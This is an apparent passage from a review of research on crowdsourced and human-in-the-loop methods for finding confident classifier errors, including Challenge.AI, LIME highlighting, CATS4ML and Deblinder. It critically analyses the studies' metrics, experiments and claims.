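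In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Karsten Maurer and Walter Bennette describe a flaw in the reward. The reward depends on the model's confidence in the inputs near an error, and hardly on its confidence in the error itself. A search can therefore get a high reward by finding many easy errors just above the 65% cut-off, as long as they lie near confident answers. When Maurer and Bennette ran 1,000 trials on samples from each of the same four datasets, checking the least confident answers above the cut-off earned a higher reward than Bansal and Weld's own search, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported.

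It is also uncertain whether rewarding variety changes much in practice. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier experiment by Bennette in which the bandit search, the coverage search and random sampling all picked inputs that were about equally spread out. This result isn't quite conclusive, because inputs can be spread out by a mathematical measure and still look repetitive to a reader.

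### How many errors should a search find?

Even a model with accurate confidence figures will make some errors above any confidence cut-off. For example, about 35 of every 100 answers it gives at 65% confidence will be wrong. Finding those 35 errors doesn't reveal a fault in the model, but the first search programs counted all of them as unknown unknowns.

Maurer and Bennette proposed a measure that takes the expected errors into account, the standardized discovery ratio:

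SDR = errors found / Σ (1 − confidence)

If the model's confidence is accurate, the expected number of errors is the sum of one minus the confidence for every answer that somebody checked, including the correct ones. Ten answers at 0.9 confidence should contain 10 × 0.1 = 1 error, so finding four gives a ratio of found to expected errors of 4. Maurer and Bennette adapted the idea from medicine, where the standardized mortality ratio compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk.

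The ratio can reverse a ranking based on the raw count, as in this made-up comparison of two searches:

| | Answers checked | Confidence of each | Errors expected | Errors found | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search A | 100 | 0.70 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Search B | 100 | 0.95 | 5 | 15 | 3 |

Search A found twice as many errors as Search B, but only as many as the model's confidence implied. Search B found a region where the model is wrong three times as often as its confidence suggests, which anyone relying on those answers would want to know.

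Small samples can give a high ratio of actual to expected errors by luck. If the confidence figures are accurate, ten answers with 0.9 confidence will contain four or more errors only about 1.3% of the time, so a ratio of 4 is fairly strong evidence of overconfidence. But they will contain two or more errors about 26% of the time, so a ratio of 2 is very weak evidence. A high ratio also doesn't prove that the search worked better than random sampling. If a model is overconfident about everything, a random sample of its answers will give a ratio above 1 too, so a developer should compare the ratio from the search with the ratio from a random sample.

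Calculating the ratio for Beat the Machine requires the classifier's confidence on every submission, but Attenberg and colleagues report it only for the errors. For pages classified with 100% confidence, the expected number of errors is zero, so a single error shows that the confidence was too high.

Maurer and Bennette also designed a search that favours overconfident answers. An error at confidence c scores log(1/(1 − c)), which is about 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Under a proportional 50-cent bonus, they would earn 45 cents and 49.5 cents. The logarithm separates the two errors much more clearly, which seems right because an error at 99% should be ten times as rare as one at 90%. On the pictures of cats and dogs, the median ratio for this search was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit search. On two collections of sentences about films, all the methods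 did about equally well. The classifier was most overconfident there just above the cut-off, where even the simplest search starts.

Bennette and colleagues later used a different clue to overconfidence. Their program changes an input little by little until the model's answer flips, then compares the amount of change with what is usual at that confidence. A person checks the answers that flipped most easily, because these may rest on a fragile cue that has little to do with what people see in the input. In experiments on three datasets, this method found errors at a higher rate than expected and beat the competing methods.

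### Rules for workers to contradict

Workers searching freely can find inputs that no collection contains, but they get little help deciding where to look. A program can guide the search, but only through existing inputs. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) combined the two approaches.

Their program first finds short, readable rules that approximate when the model answers confidently. For film reviews, one rule might be that the model confidently calls a review positive if it contains "best" but not "bad". The program then shows a worker a rule and a review that fits it. If the review is negative, the worker reports it, and the program has found a confident error. If it is positive, the worker has to rewrite it to be negative but still fit the rule. "One of the best films of the year" could become "The best thing about this film is that it ends". If the model confidently calls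 the new sentence positive, the worker has created a confident error. A worker who can't think of a suitable change can reject the task. A bandit method again chooses the next rule, based on how often each rule has led to errors so far.

Vandenhof and Law tested this with Mechanical Turk workers, using film reviews, food reviews, and spam and non-spam text messages. After subtracting costs, their method's return was 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher, respectively, than that of Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit search. Part of this advantage comes from letting workers write new texts, whereas the bandit search could only choose among existing ones. Workers found many errors in the existing texts and created many others.

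They also tested which parts of the method mattered. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with the bandit method. Showing workers the rules helped a lot with food reviews and text messages, but not with film reviews. The rules for film reviews had a precision of only 60.7%, so text that satisfied a rule often didn't get the confident answer the rule predicted. Rules may need to be reasonably accurate before they help workers find the model's mistakes.

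### From patterns to more errors

A worker who has seen several confident errors may notice what they have in common, which can be more valuable than finding another error. *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection* (Liu, Guerra and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a method called Patterned Beat the Machine. People look at errors and describe patterns in them. The method uses these patterns to train a second classifier, which searches far more inputs than people could read for ones on which the first classifier is likely to be confidently wrong.

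Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, used patterns to repair models. People first guessed why a model had made a confident error, then suggested a different weakness it might also have. For example, a model misjudged a film review when the word "haphazard", describing the use of stock footage, was changed to "thoughtless". One person suggested that replacing "bad" with "evil" might have a similar effect. People then wrote new training examples based on these guesses. Retraining on the examples reduced the number of confident errors by 15.78% on average, with little change in accuracy. The reduction was 22.37% when the language model GPT-3.5 did the guessing and writing. The repaired models, BERT and Llama 2, are now old. Lippmann and colleagues also acknowledge that a drop in errors is only indirect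 evidence that the guesses were right, since nobody knew where the models' real blind spots were.

These methods suit text, because anybody can write a sentence. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, point out that it isn't realistic to ask workers to create photographs and that patterns in complex images are hard to define, so they used people's descriptions of existing pictures instead. Their program measures how alike pictures are in two ways, using the descriptions and using the features that the classifier relies on. It treats a confident answer as suspect when the two measures disagree strongly. People label the most suspect pictures, the classifier trains on them, and the process repeats.

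In one example, a classifier trained on zebras, birds and trains labelled an aeroplane as a bird with a confidence of 0.999. It could not have given the right label, because "aeroplane" was not one of its classes. After several rounds, the classifier made fewer errors, and its confidence in some of the remaining errors fell. Those errors had become known unknowns, which an ordinary check of low-confidence answers could catch.

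### A public hunt for difficult photographs

People can also look for existing photographs that a model gets wrong. Google researchers organised a public competition to do this, called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), which ran until 30 April 2021. Aroyo and Paritosh explain that participants searched Open Images, a large public collection of photographs, for pictures that image classifiers would confidently get wrong. They submitted each picture with one of 24 chosen labels. A submission scored if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models gave the label. The same photograph could score twice, once with a label the models wrongly applied and once with a label they wrongly left out.

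The photographs had to be unmanipulated. Programs can add calculated noise to a picture to make a classifier fail, but Aroyo and Paritosh thought they could learn more about failures in everyday use from real photographs. Averaging over several models made it harder to score with a picture that confused only one of them. However, the scoring rule as they describe it required only disagreement with the average, so some winning pictures may not have been high-confidence errors.

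Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) described the kinds of failure the organisers hoped to find. Some would involve rare things that a model may not have been trained on, such as a particular breed of dog. Others would be tricky because of the angle or framing, but a person could work them out from context. For example, a dog is unlikely to be up a tree, and a ring with frosting is probably a doughnut. A racing car seen from an odd angle through the shimmer of a hot track would be both rare and tricky. Training on more pictures of a rare breed may fix the first kind of failure, but it won't teach a model to use context.

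The competition drew about 13,000 submissions. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* reports that the organisers derived a set of failure modes from these and built a new test set, which they call a "black-swan" benchmark. The submissions are attempts, so there may be far fewer validated errors.

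## How does Challenge.AI generate, check and sort errors?

Challenge.AI has four stages: generation, validation, categorisation and analysis. These stages match four needs that Fu and colleagues identified in their interviews with the five developers. Fu and colleagues also tested two writing aids for the crowd workers. Workers who had the aids were faster, but there is little evidence that the aids made them better at fooling the model.

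### What the developers needed

The five developers worked at an IT company and knew sentiment analysis well. D1, an engineer, had built classifiers for several languages, as well as the target model. D2, a product manager, had analysed errors in French models. D3, D4 and D5 were research scientists. Each interview took about half an hour.

The developers described a cycle of building, training, testing and refining, in which they tested mostly with summary figures such as overall and per-label accuracy. D3's doubts about this approach led to the generation stage, where the crowd supplies more varied sentences. Some developers preferred human-labelled data for its high quality, so other workers validate each sentence. Developers also wanted particular kinds of input, such as D2's male and female names, so somebody had to sort the sentences.

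The fourth need was a way to pick out the errors that matter. D2 said that people "think the model sucks" when it labels a negative sentence positive, but can understand the mistake when it labels an ambiguous positive sentence neutral.

Fu and colleagues first had to decide which kinds of sentence to request from the crowd. They gave each developer a spreadsheet of 200 errors the target model had made on the Twitter test set, with an empty column for categories. One developer, D2, noticed that the model had labelled a tweet praising an educational charity as negative, and guessed that it couldn't handle the phrase "shout out". The sessions produced two categories. "Subtle sentiment cues" covers sentences whose positive or negative sentiment is only faintly expressed, and "mixed sentiment" covers sentences with both positive and negative cues. Because the work was tiring, each developer got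 through only about a dozen of the 200 errors, so they may have missed other common patterns.

### Writing the sentences

A worker first reads a page of instructions with examples of the requested category. Most examples show both the correct label and the model's wrong one. The worker then writes a sentence of at least five words, tries it on the live model as Jane did, and clicks "I win" if the model's label seems wrong. Otherwise the worker can try again or give up. Attempts are unlimited, but duplicates, copies of the examples and non-English sentences earn nothing.

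In the crowd experiment, workers earned one cent for taking part, five cents for each validated error and another five if the error belonged to the requested category. Fu and colleagues set these rates to match others on the platform, Figure Eight, and to be "slightly generous". But the 112 workers earned at most about $13.60 in total. The reported times suggest they spent a little over nine hours writing between them, so they made roughly $1.50 an hour.

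The second bonus gives workers a reason to write what the developer asked for. But neither bonus rewards variety, so a worker who finds one successful trick earns as much by repeating it as by looking for another.

One of the two writing aids gives the worker a starting sentence, which they can edit, instead of an empty box. The sentence is chosen at random from the model's earlier errors in one category. This saves typing, but if the worker changes only a word or two and the model fails again, the developer has paid for an error close to one already in the collection.

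In *DynaSent*, Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of starting sentences alone. They used Dynabench to collect sentences that fool a sentiment classifier, and ran small pilots with and without a sentence for workers to edit. These starting sentences came from ordinary Yelp reviews and were not known errors. Some workers made small changes and others rewrote most of the sentence, but almost none ignored it completely. The edited sentences were longer, had a more varied vocabulary and looked more like natural reviews than those written from scratch.

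Workers who wrote sentences from scratch tended to reuse the same tricks. Many found that the model failed when a sentence repeated someone else's praise and then contradicted it, and dozens of sentences followed the pattern "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Potts and colleagues therefore gave workers starting sentences for the rest of the project. They didn't report whether these made workers faster or more successful, which Fu and colleagues measured.

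### How LIME highlights words

The other aid is the highlighting that showed Jane which words had misled the model about her tea complaint. Challenge.AI gets it from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain one answer from any classifier. Ribeiro later led the work on CheckList. LIME doesn't need to look inside the classifier. For a sentence, it works as follows:

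1. Make many copies of the sentence, each with some randomly chosen words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Find the simple formula that best reproduces these probabilities by adding a fixed amount for each word that is present.

The amount for each word is its estimated contribution to the label. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

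Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the classifier's probability for it and g(z) is the formula's estimate. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as that distance grows. LIME also limits how many words the formula can use, because people would struggle to make sense of hundreds of small contributions.

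Take a made-up text that contains only the words "very good":

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
| --- | --- |
| very good | 0.90 |
| good | 0.80 |
| very | 0.40 |
| neither | 0.35 |

If all four versions count equally, the best formula adds 0.475 for "good" and 0.075 for "very". A worker who wants to change the model's answer should therefore try changing "good" first.

Challenge.AI turns these figures into background colours: green for words that push towards positive, red for negative and yellow for neutral. In another imagined case from Fu and colleagues, Jane writes "Crowdsourcing is an excellent approach to utilize human intelligence", which the model correctly labels positive. The word "excellent" is green, so Jane replaces it with "effective", and the model then classifies the sentence as neutral.

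Fu and colleagues count this as a success for Jane, but "effective" is milder than "excellent" for human readers too. If most validators also read the new sentence as neutral, the model was right and Jane earns nothing. Even if they read it as positive, the model's mistake is the kind that D2 thought people could understand. The tea complaint is a better find, because the model mistook a negative sentence for a positive one.

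### How far can workers trust the highlighting?

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME can expose a fault that measuring accuracy misses. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

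However, adding up separate contributions works badly when the meaning depends on how words combine. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive, "bad" alone 0.10, "not" alone 0.30 and an empty text 0.50. If the four texts count equally, the best-fitting formula adds 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". This makes "bad" look slightly positive, although the classifier rates that word alone as strongly negative. The formula also misses all four probabilities by more than 0.2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such a formula may not explain this behaviour faithfully. They suggest showing users an estimate of how well it fits, but Fu and colleagues don't mention giving workers one.

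D4, one of the developers, was similarly puzzled that LIME marked no word as negative in "I can run longer now", which the model had labelled negative. LIME marked "can" as positive and "longer" as neutral. The label may have come from the combination of words, but D4 couldn't tell from the colours.

Because LIME removes words at random, it can also explain the same answer differently each time it is run. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method was "fairly robust" to this, but *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists several later studies that found it unstable. It also notes that users can't tell whether a change in the explanation comes from LIME or the model. A Challenge.AI worker could therefore mistake random variation in LIME's explanations for a clue about the model.

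Even a faithful explanation is useful to a worker only if it helps her predict what the model will do next. When Jane swaps "excellent" for "effective", she is guessing how the change will affect the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested whether explanations help people make such guesses and predict the model's answers to new inputs. LIME clearly helped with both tasks on tabular data. No method clearly helped with both on text, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a benefit. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that earlier research on questions about pictures also found no definite benefit.

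In those studies, people made predictions, whereas workers in Challenge.AI can try a change and see the result. This may make explanations less necessary, since a worker can find the important word by replacing a few words in turn. It also means that a misleading highlight wastes only one attempt.

Other researchers had the same idea at about the same time. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) describes an interface in which people write questions that a question-answering system gets wrong but other people can answer. The writers see the system's answers and explanations of them. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) describes an interface for skilled question writers. It still highlights the words behind a model's prediction, and it updates the feedback as they type.

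### Checking the claims

When a worker clicks "I win", different workers check the claim. They first decide whether the sentence is in English and makes sense, then rate its sentiment. Each sentence gets at least five judgments, at $0.016 each. Hidden test questions catch careless validators, and the system rejects the work of those who miss too many.

Five judgments of a sentence cost eight cents, more than the basic bonus for writing it. Checking the 183 errors that passed validation must therefore have cost at least $14.64, more than the writers earned in total. Checking the claims that failed validation also cost money.

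Validators check a sentence only if its writer claims to have fooled the model. If a worker writes a mildly negative sentence and accepts the model's answer of "neutral", the developers never see the error. The number of validated errors can therefore understate how often the model failed during the test. Validators' mistakes also affect the count, as discussed in a later section.

A vote among five people may not produce a majority when there are three labels, because the votes can split two, two and one. Potts and colleagues also collected five judgments per sentence, and accepted a label only if at least three people chose it. About 12% of the training sentences from their Dynabench round had no majority. For the sentences they used to test models, they required four votes out of five.

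*DynaSent* also let validators answer "mixed", which was the majority choice for another 18% of those training sentences. Challenge.AI asks validators for a positive, negative or neutral label, even when the worker has deliberately written a sentence with mixed sentiment. If three of the five validators lean towards negative and the model predicts positive, the sentence counts as a validated error. In *DynaSent*, the same people might have called it mixed, and Potts and colleagues kept mixed sentences out of their test sets. Since mixed sentiment was one of the two categories that earned workers extra pay, leaving out the "mixed" label could noticeably affect how many errors Challenge.AI finds.

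### Sorting the errors and measuring "robustness"

Validators chose a category for each sentence while rating its sentiment. Besides the two requested categories, they could choose "questions", which came from a comment by D1, or "others". A sentence went into "no majority" if the validators couldn't agree on a category.

Workers were better at writing errors than at writing the kind requested. Of the 183 validated errors, validators put 23 in "subtle sentiment cues" and 44 in "mixed sentiment", about 37% in total. Workers had made 249 attempts at the first category and 306 at the second, so if all of these errors came from workers who were asked for them, only 9% and 14% of attempts, respectively, produced the requested kind.

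For each category, Challenge.AI displays a figure that Fu and colleagues call robustness:

Robustness = N_categ / N_valid

N_valid is the number of sentences that the validators judged to have fooled the model, and N_categ is the number of those that also belong to the category. Fu and colleagues explain that a high value means the crowd finds it easy to write such errors. "Robust" normally describes a model that is hard to fool, so a developer could easily take a high value to mean the opposite.

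The ratio is also a poor measure of how often the model fails in a category, because it ignores the sentences the model got right. Suppose a crowd finds 40 mixed-sentiment errors and 60 others, which gives mixed sentiment a robustness of 40%. The developers improve the model, and when the crowd tries the same number of sentences again, it finds 20 mixed-sentiment errors and 30 others. The model now fails half as often, but the robustness is still 40%. Dividing the failures in a category by the attempts in that category would show the improvement.

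The published values also seem inconsistent. Fu and colleagues put the robustness of subtle cues at about 16%, higher than that of mixed sentiment. But the counts of 23 and 44 out of 183 give 13% for subtle cues and 24% for mixed sentiment, which reverses the order. Perhaps their picture of the interface shows data from a different run.

### Scoring how serious an error is

To help developers find the errors that matter, Challenge.AI gives each one a severity score:

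S = ½ × human agreement + ½ × model confidence

Human agreement is the share of validators who chose the majority label. If three of five validators label a sentence positive, agreement is 0.6. The idea is that errors are serious when people are sure of the right answer and the model gives a wrong one with high confidence, and that developers can ignore errors when confidence is low on both sides. This fits D5's lenient view of errors on ambiguous sentences.

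Averaging the two figures doesn't fully achieve this, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other:

| | Human agreement | Model confidence | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Sentence B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Two of the five validators disagreed with the majority about sentence A, so the "error" may be a matter of opinion. Everyone agreed about sentence B, so the model is plainly wrong, but its low confidence gave some warning. A developer might drop A from the collection and look for more training examples like B. Multiplying agreement by confidence instead of averaging them would give 0.6 for both sentences, so it wouldn't distinguish them either. Showing the two figures in separate columns would be more useful.

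The score also leaves out the distinction D2 made in the interviews. If agreement and confidence are the same, calling a negative sentence positive scores no higher than calling it neutral. Developers could fix this by giving more weight to errors that reverse the sentiment.

The score is also rather coarse because there are only five validators. If one of them switches sides, agreement changes by 0.2 and severity by 0.1, which could push a sentence over one of the two cut-offs that Fu and colleagues set by hand to divide errors into high, middle and low severity.

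The developers see the results at three levels. A bar chart shows how many errors of each severity fall into each category. A word cloud shows the words that LIME marked as carrying sentiment, with more frequent words in larger type. A table lists the sentences with their true and predicted labels, category and severity. Clicking on a bar updates the cloud, and clicking on a word filters the table. A developer who spots a new pattern, as D4 did with "he" and "she", can define a new category and ask the crowd for more errors.

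This takes time because the workers first have to write, check and sort the new sentences. D2 suggested adding an input box so that developers could try their own sentences immediately.

### Did the writing aids make the crowd more effective?

In their abstract, Fu and colleagues say the crowd workflow is "more effective with the help of machine learning techniques". They base this on an experiment with 112 workers, each of whom saw one of two versions of the writing page. The baseline version had an empty box and no highlighting, while the assisted version had both a starting sentence and LIME highlighting.

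Their caption names the baseline first, so its results are presumably those in the first column:

| | Baseline | Assisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers | 66 | 46 |
| Attempts | 262 | 293 |
| Validated errors | 75 | 108 |
| Attempts per worker | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Validated errors per 100 attempts | 28.6 | 36.9 |

Assisted workers took an average of 56.4 seconds per attempt, 13.8% less than the baseline group's 65.4 seconds. The difference is only just statistically significant (t = 1.9977, p < 0.05). The average success rate per worker was almost the same in the two groups, at 38.2% and 37.7%. Fu and colleagues suggest that workers may not have understood the colours and that randomly chosen starting sentences may not have helped.

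The per-worker averages don't match the pooled success rates in the last row of the table because they count every worker equally, regardless of how many attempts each made. If one worker succeeds on a single attempt and another succeeds once in nine, their average rate is about 56%, but their pooled rate is 20%, or two successes in ten attempts. In the baseline group, the average of about 38% is well above the pooled rate of 28.6%, so the workers who made many attempts must have had lower success rates than those who made few. In the assisted group, the two figures are nearly equal.

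The pooled rates are only weak evidence that the aids improved success. The gap would be significant (p ≈ 0.04) if all 555 attempts were independent, but attempts by the same person are not, and a few persistent workers with little success could have pulled down the baseline rate. The comparison also assumes that the first column is the baseline group. If it is the assisted group, the pooled rates suggest that the aids reduced success.

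The gain in speed may not come from the aids either. Assisted workers made more attempts each, and people usually get faster once they know a task. If a worker's first attempt takes two minutes and every later one takes 45 seconds, four attempts will average about 64 seconds and six will average about 58, even without aids. That is most of the difference Fu and colleagues found. Comparing assisted and unassisted workers on their first attempts, then on their second, and so on, would help rule this out.

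Fu and colleagues conclude that the aids help workers spend less time on a sentence that can fool the model, but they timed all attempts, including unsuccessful ones. *Models in the Loop* (2021), which tests language models as writing aids, uses a better measure, the median time per validated error, which reflects both speed and success. Fu and colleagues don't report it, but their averages allow a rough estimate. With a success rate of about 38% in both groups, a validated error took around 172 seconds in the baseline group and 149 in the assisted group. With the pooled rates, the times are about 228 and 153 seconds. The time saving is therefore about 14% or 33%, depending on how one averages, and the second figure shares the problems of the pooled rates.

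Even if the aids did save time, the experiment can't show which one was responsible, because the assisted group always had both LIME and a starting sentence. Fu and colleagues think workers may have been faster because editing a sentence is quicker than writing one, which would be an effect of the starting sentence. LIME could have added to the gain, made no difference or slowed workers down while they studied the colours. Yet elsewhere in the paper they write that explanations help the crowd fool the model. To test each aid's effect, they would need four groups: one with no aid, one with only LIME, one with only a starting sentence and one with both. They planned a larger study to separate the two effects.

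The result is therefore more fairly described as "faster" than "more effective", and it applies to the two aids together. The comparison does not test the rest of the workflow, because both groups used the same live model, bonuses and validators.

The paper's table lists 555 attempts and 183 validated errors, so the crowd succeeded about a third of the time. But when Fu and colleagues introduce the second round of interviews, they describe all 555 sentences as having made the model fail, which makes the crowd look far more successful than it was.

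### IBM's patent application

Three of the paper's co-authors later adapted the design to test models that find and classify names and other key terms in text. An IT department might use such a model to pick out actions and components from its computer logs. IBM filed a patent application for the system, *Crowdsourced Proactive Testing System for Named Entity Recognition Models in IT Support* (Liu, Xu and Akkiraju, 2021), on 17 June 2020, and the patent office published it on 23 December 2021.

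The application keeps much of the design, including LIME, the editable starting sentence, the bonuses, the hidden test questions and the severity score. It also keeps the robustness ratio but describes it as how suitable a test sample is for a category. This is a third meaning of "robustness", and it doesn't fit a ratio calculated from many samples.

Challenge.AI's new features include a separate group of workers who can sort the errors after the validators have finished, and an option for workers to give a reason for disagreeing with the model. The crowd can also consist of a company's own employees, which is useful for tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as interpreting a line in a server log, rather than tasks most people can do, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

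The biggest change is that the process now ends with improving the model, which Challenge.AI left to the developers. Liu, Xu and Akkiraju expect a model to perform better the more of these errors it trains on. Attenberg and colleagues, however, warned that such training can also do harm. The application contains no experiment that would resolve this disagreement, and it doesn't show that IBM ever built the system.

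## Do developers discover failures they did not know about?

Developers who read errors found by a crowd usually form new ideas about what is wrong with their model, but researchers have rarely checked whether those ideas are right. Fu and colleagues base their claim that Challenge.AI reveals unknown errors on two rounds of interviews with five people, and they don't report testing either of the new patterns that emerged from the interviews. Better evidence comes from a Microsoft team that found unknown bugs in its own product, though it didn't use a crowd.

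### What counts as a discovery?

Almost every sentence a crowd writes is new to the developers, so a new error alone is not much of a discovery. Finding a failure mode, which is a recurring kind of error, is more useful because developers can act on it. A failure mode counts as a discovery here if the developers had not already suspected it, it recurs on fresh inputs, and their usual tests had not shown it.

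Suppose a developer reads Jane's complaint about the tea and decides that the model can't handle sarcasm. To check, someone writes 100 new sarcastic complaints and 100 sincere ones. If the model gets 60 of the sarcastic complaints wrong and 10 of the sincere ones, the weakness is real. If it gets 12 and 10 wrong, the error on the tea sentence may have been an isolated one. Even a real weakness wouldn't be a new discovery if the team had asked for sarcastic sentences because it suspected a problem, or if sarcastic tweets already stood out among the errors on its fixed test set.

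### Two rounds of interviews

In the first round, each developer spent about 40 minutes sorting errors from the Twitter test set, which led to the two categories that Challenge.AI paid extra for. D1, D4 and D5 found it hard to see patterns, and D4 and D5 also disagreed with some of the human labels. D4 pointed to a tweet about Google possibly "screwing up" a launch. Its human label was neutral, but D4 thought it sounded negative, and the model had also classified it as negative.

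In the second round of sessions, which lasted about 45 minutes each, the developers explored the crowd's errors in Challenge.AI's interface while thinking aloud. Fu and colleagues count two patterns from these sessions as new.

The developer D4 noticed a difference between "he" and "she" while exploring the word cloud. D4 hadn't expected pronouns to matter to a sentiment model, but the largest word in the cloud was "I", ahead of "good". D4's suspicion about "he" rested on eight sentences, four of them negative.

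Nobody had mentioned pronouns in the first round, so this may well have been new to the team, though D2's team had once tested for differences between male and female names. But there were only eight sentences, and if each were equally likely to get any of the three labels, four or more would be negative about 26% of the time. Other words in those sentences could also explain the labels.

The obvious check is to replace "he" with "she" in the same sentences and see whether the model's answer changes. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped people's names in tests of commercial sentiment services, Google's answer changed noticeably on 15.1% of tweets and Amazon's on 9.1%. Since a model may react to any change of name, a fair test of gender would compare "he" and "she" swaps with other swaps that shouldn't matter. Fu and colleagues could also have looked at the Twitter test set, whose 12,284 labelled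 sentences must include many with each pronoun. They don't report either check.

D1 found the other pattern by reading severe errors in the mixed-sentiment category. D1 thought some of these sentences were reversed rather than mixed, because the part before "but" only introduced the part after it, which gave the sentence its meaning. D1 then searched for "however" and found no sentences, but Fu and colleagues still name it as one of the words in the new category.

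This pattern is less clearly new. D3 had already asked about mixed sentences with "but" in the first round, and three of the five examples in the workers' instructions contained "but", so workers were likely to write such sentences whether or not the model was especially bad at them. D1 added the observation that many of these sentences have a clear answer, which matters to anyone labelling them.

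The search for "however" may have found nothing because the model handles such sentences well or because the workers didn't write any. D1 suspected the model would do badly on sentences with reversing words and wanted to test it on more of them. Results from other models suggest this suspicion was reasonable. All three commercial services that Ribeiro and colleagues tested failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

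The interviews also had no control group. In the second round, the developers had new errors, a better interface and a second try at the task. D2 said that reading 200 errors in the first session had been impossible and admitted, "I did not do a good job last time". D4 might still have noticed "he", and D1 "but", if Fu and colleagues had loaded the Twitter errors into the new interface.

### D2's objection

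A developer who finds a pattern by looking only at errors cannot tell how often the system fails on it, which was D2's trouble with the two "Trump" sentences. In D2's words, the errors "could be 99% of the instances", or they could be less than 1%.

Comparing error counts doesn't show whether a model fails more often on one group of sentences than another, because the counts also depend on how many sentences workers wrote for each group. Suppose a developer finds eight errors with "he" and four with "she". If workers wrote 80 sentences with "he" and 40 with "she", the model failed on 10% of each. If they wrote 40 of each, it failed on 20% of the "he" sentences and 10% of the "she" sentences.

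Showing developers the sentences that didn't fool the model would take some work, because validators hadn't checked them. For a pattern that depends on one word, Fu and colleagues suggest searching existing text for sentences that contain that word, which may be cheaper and faster than asking a crowd. The search would also find sentences the model labels correctly.

### Deblinder

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) presents Deblinder, a system that lets developers check a suspected pattern of errors on new inputs. The researchers tried it on a classifier that decides whether the person in a photograph is wearing glasses. They had trained the classifier on pictures from a collection of more than 160,000 celebrity portraits, and it was over 99% accurate.

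Workers on Mechanical Turk each saw three pictures the classifier got wrong and wrote a sentence about why they thought it had failed. One worker blamed rimless, reflective glasses. The task took about five minutes and paid $1. Workers wrote 163 of these sentences, which Cabrera and colleagues call failure reports.

Cabrera and colleagues already had a set of labelled pictures that the classifier had got wrong, so the crowd workers only had to explain the errors, not find them. Deblinder is also meant for real products, where users would run into failures and report them, but the study didn't test that use.

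Deblinder picks out key phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map. Phrases with similar meanings are close together, such as "frames" and "rims" in one area and "helmet" and "hat" in another. Common phrases are in larger type. A developer who sees a pattern writes it down as a hypothesis and attaches the reports that support it.

Cabrera and colleagues explain why the reports alone don't prove a hypothesis. The reports cover only failures, so the classifier may be right about most people with clear glasses, as D2 also objected. The workers' explanations may also be wrong. Perhaps the errors occurred because the people with clear glasses were all wearing them low on the face.

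Developers can check a hypothesis in two ways. They can search the photo site Flickr for more pictures of people with clear glasses, run the classifier on them and count its mistakes, which shows how common the failure is, at least among pictures on Flickr. They can also edit a picture, for instance by darkening the frames, and see whether the classifier then detects the glasses, which helps to show what causes the failure.

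Ten practitioners tried Deblinder in sessions of up to an hour. Eight were doctoral students and two were developers at software companies, and none of them had built the classifier. Each was asked for two or three hypotheses. Eight people got their ideas from the map, and two arrived with ideas of their own. Cabrera and colleagues merged the similar ones:

| Hypothesis: the classifier fails on | Participants |
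| --- | --- |
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Hidden eyes | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| People looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows that look like frames | 1 |
| Shadows over the eyes | 1 |
| Oddly positioned glasses | 1 |

The agreement on rims shows that different people can find the same pattern in the reports. It is weaker evidence about the classifier, because all ten people read the same 163 reports. They also tried the checks on extra pictures, but Cabrera and colleagues don't say how often the classifier failed on these for any of the eight hypotheses. None of the participants had built the classifier, so the study can't show whether its developers would have been surprised. One participant did not realise at first that the reports covered only misclassified pictures. A developer who made the same mistake could easily take a list of errors for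 a fair sample.

Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the classifier to see whether the hypotheses were useful. They started with random subsets of the original training pictures and added one of three sets:

- 600 more pictures from the original collection
- 644 ordinary pictures from the web, of people with and without glasses
- 673 web pictures that matched common hypotheses, showing clear glasses or covered faces, including covered faces without glasses

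They scored each version with F1, which combines the share of glasses wearers the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The targeted pictures gave the best score at almost every training size. The ordinary web pictures also beat the extra pictures from the original collection, so part of the gain probably came from the new source. The benefit shrank as the original training data grew to tens of thousands of pictures.

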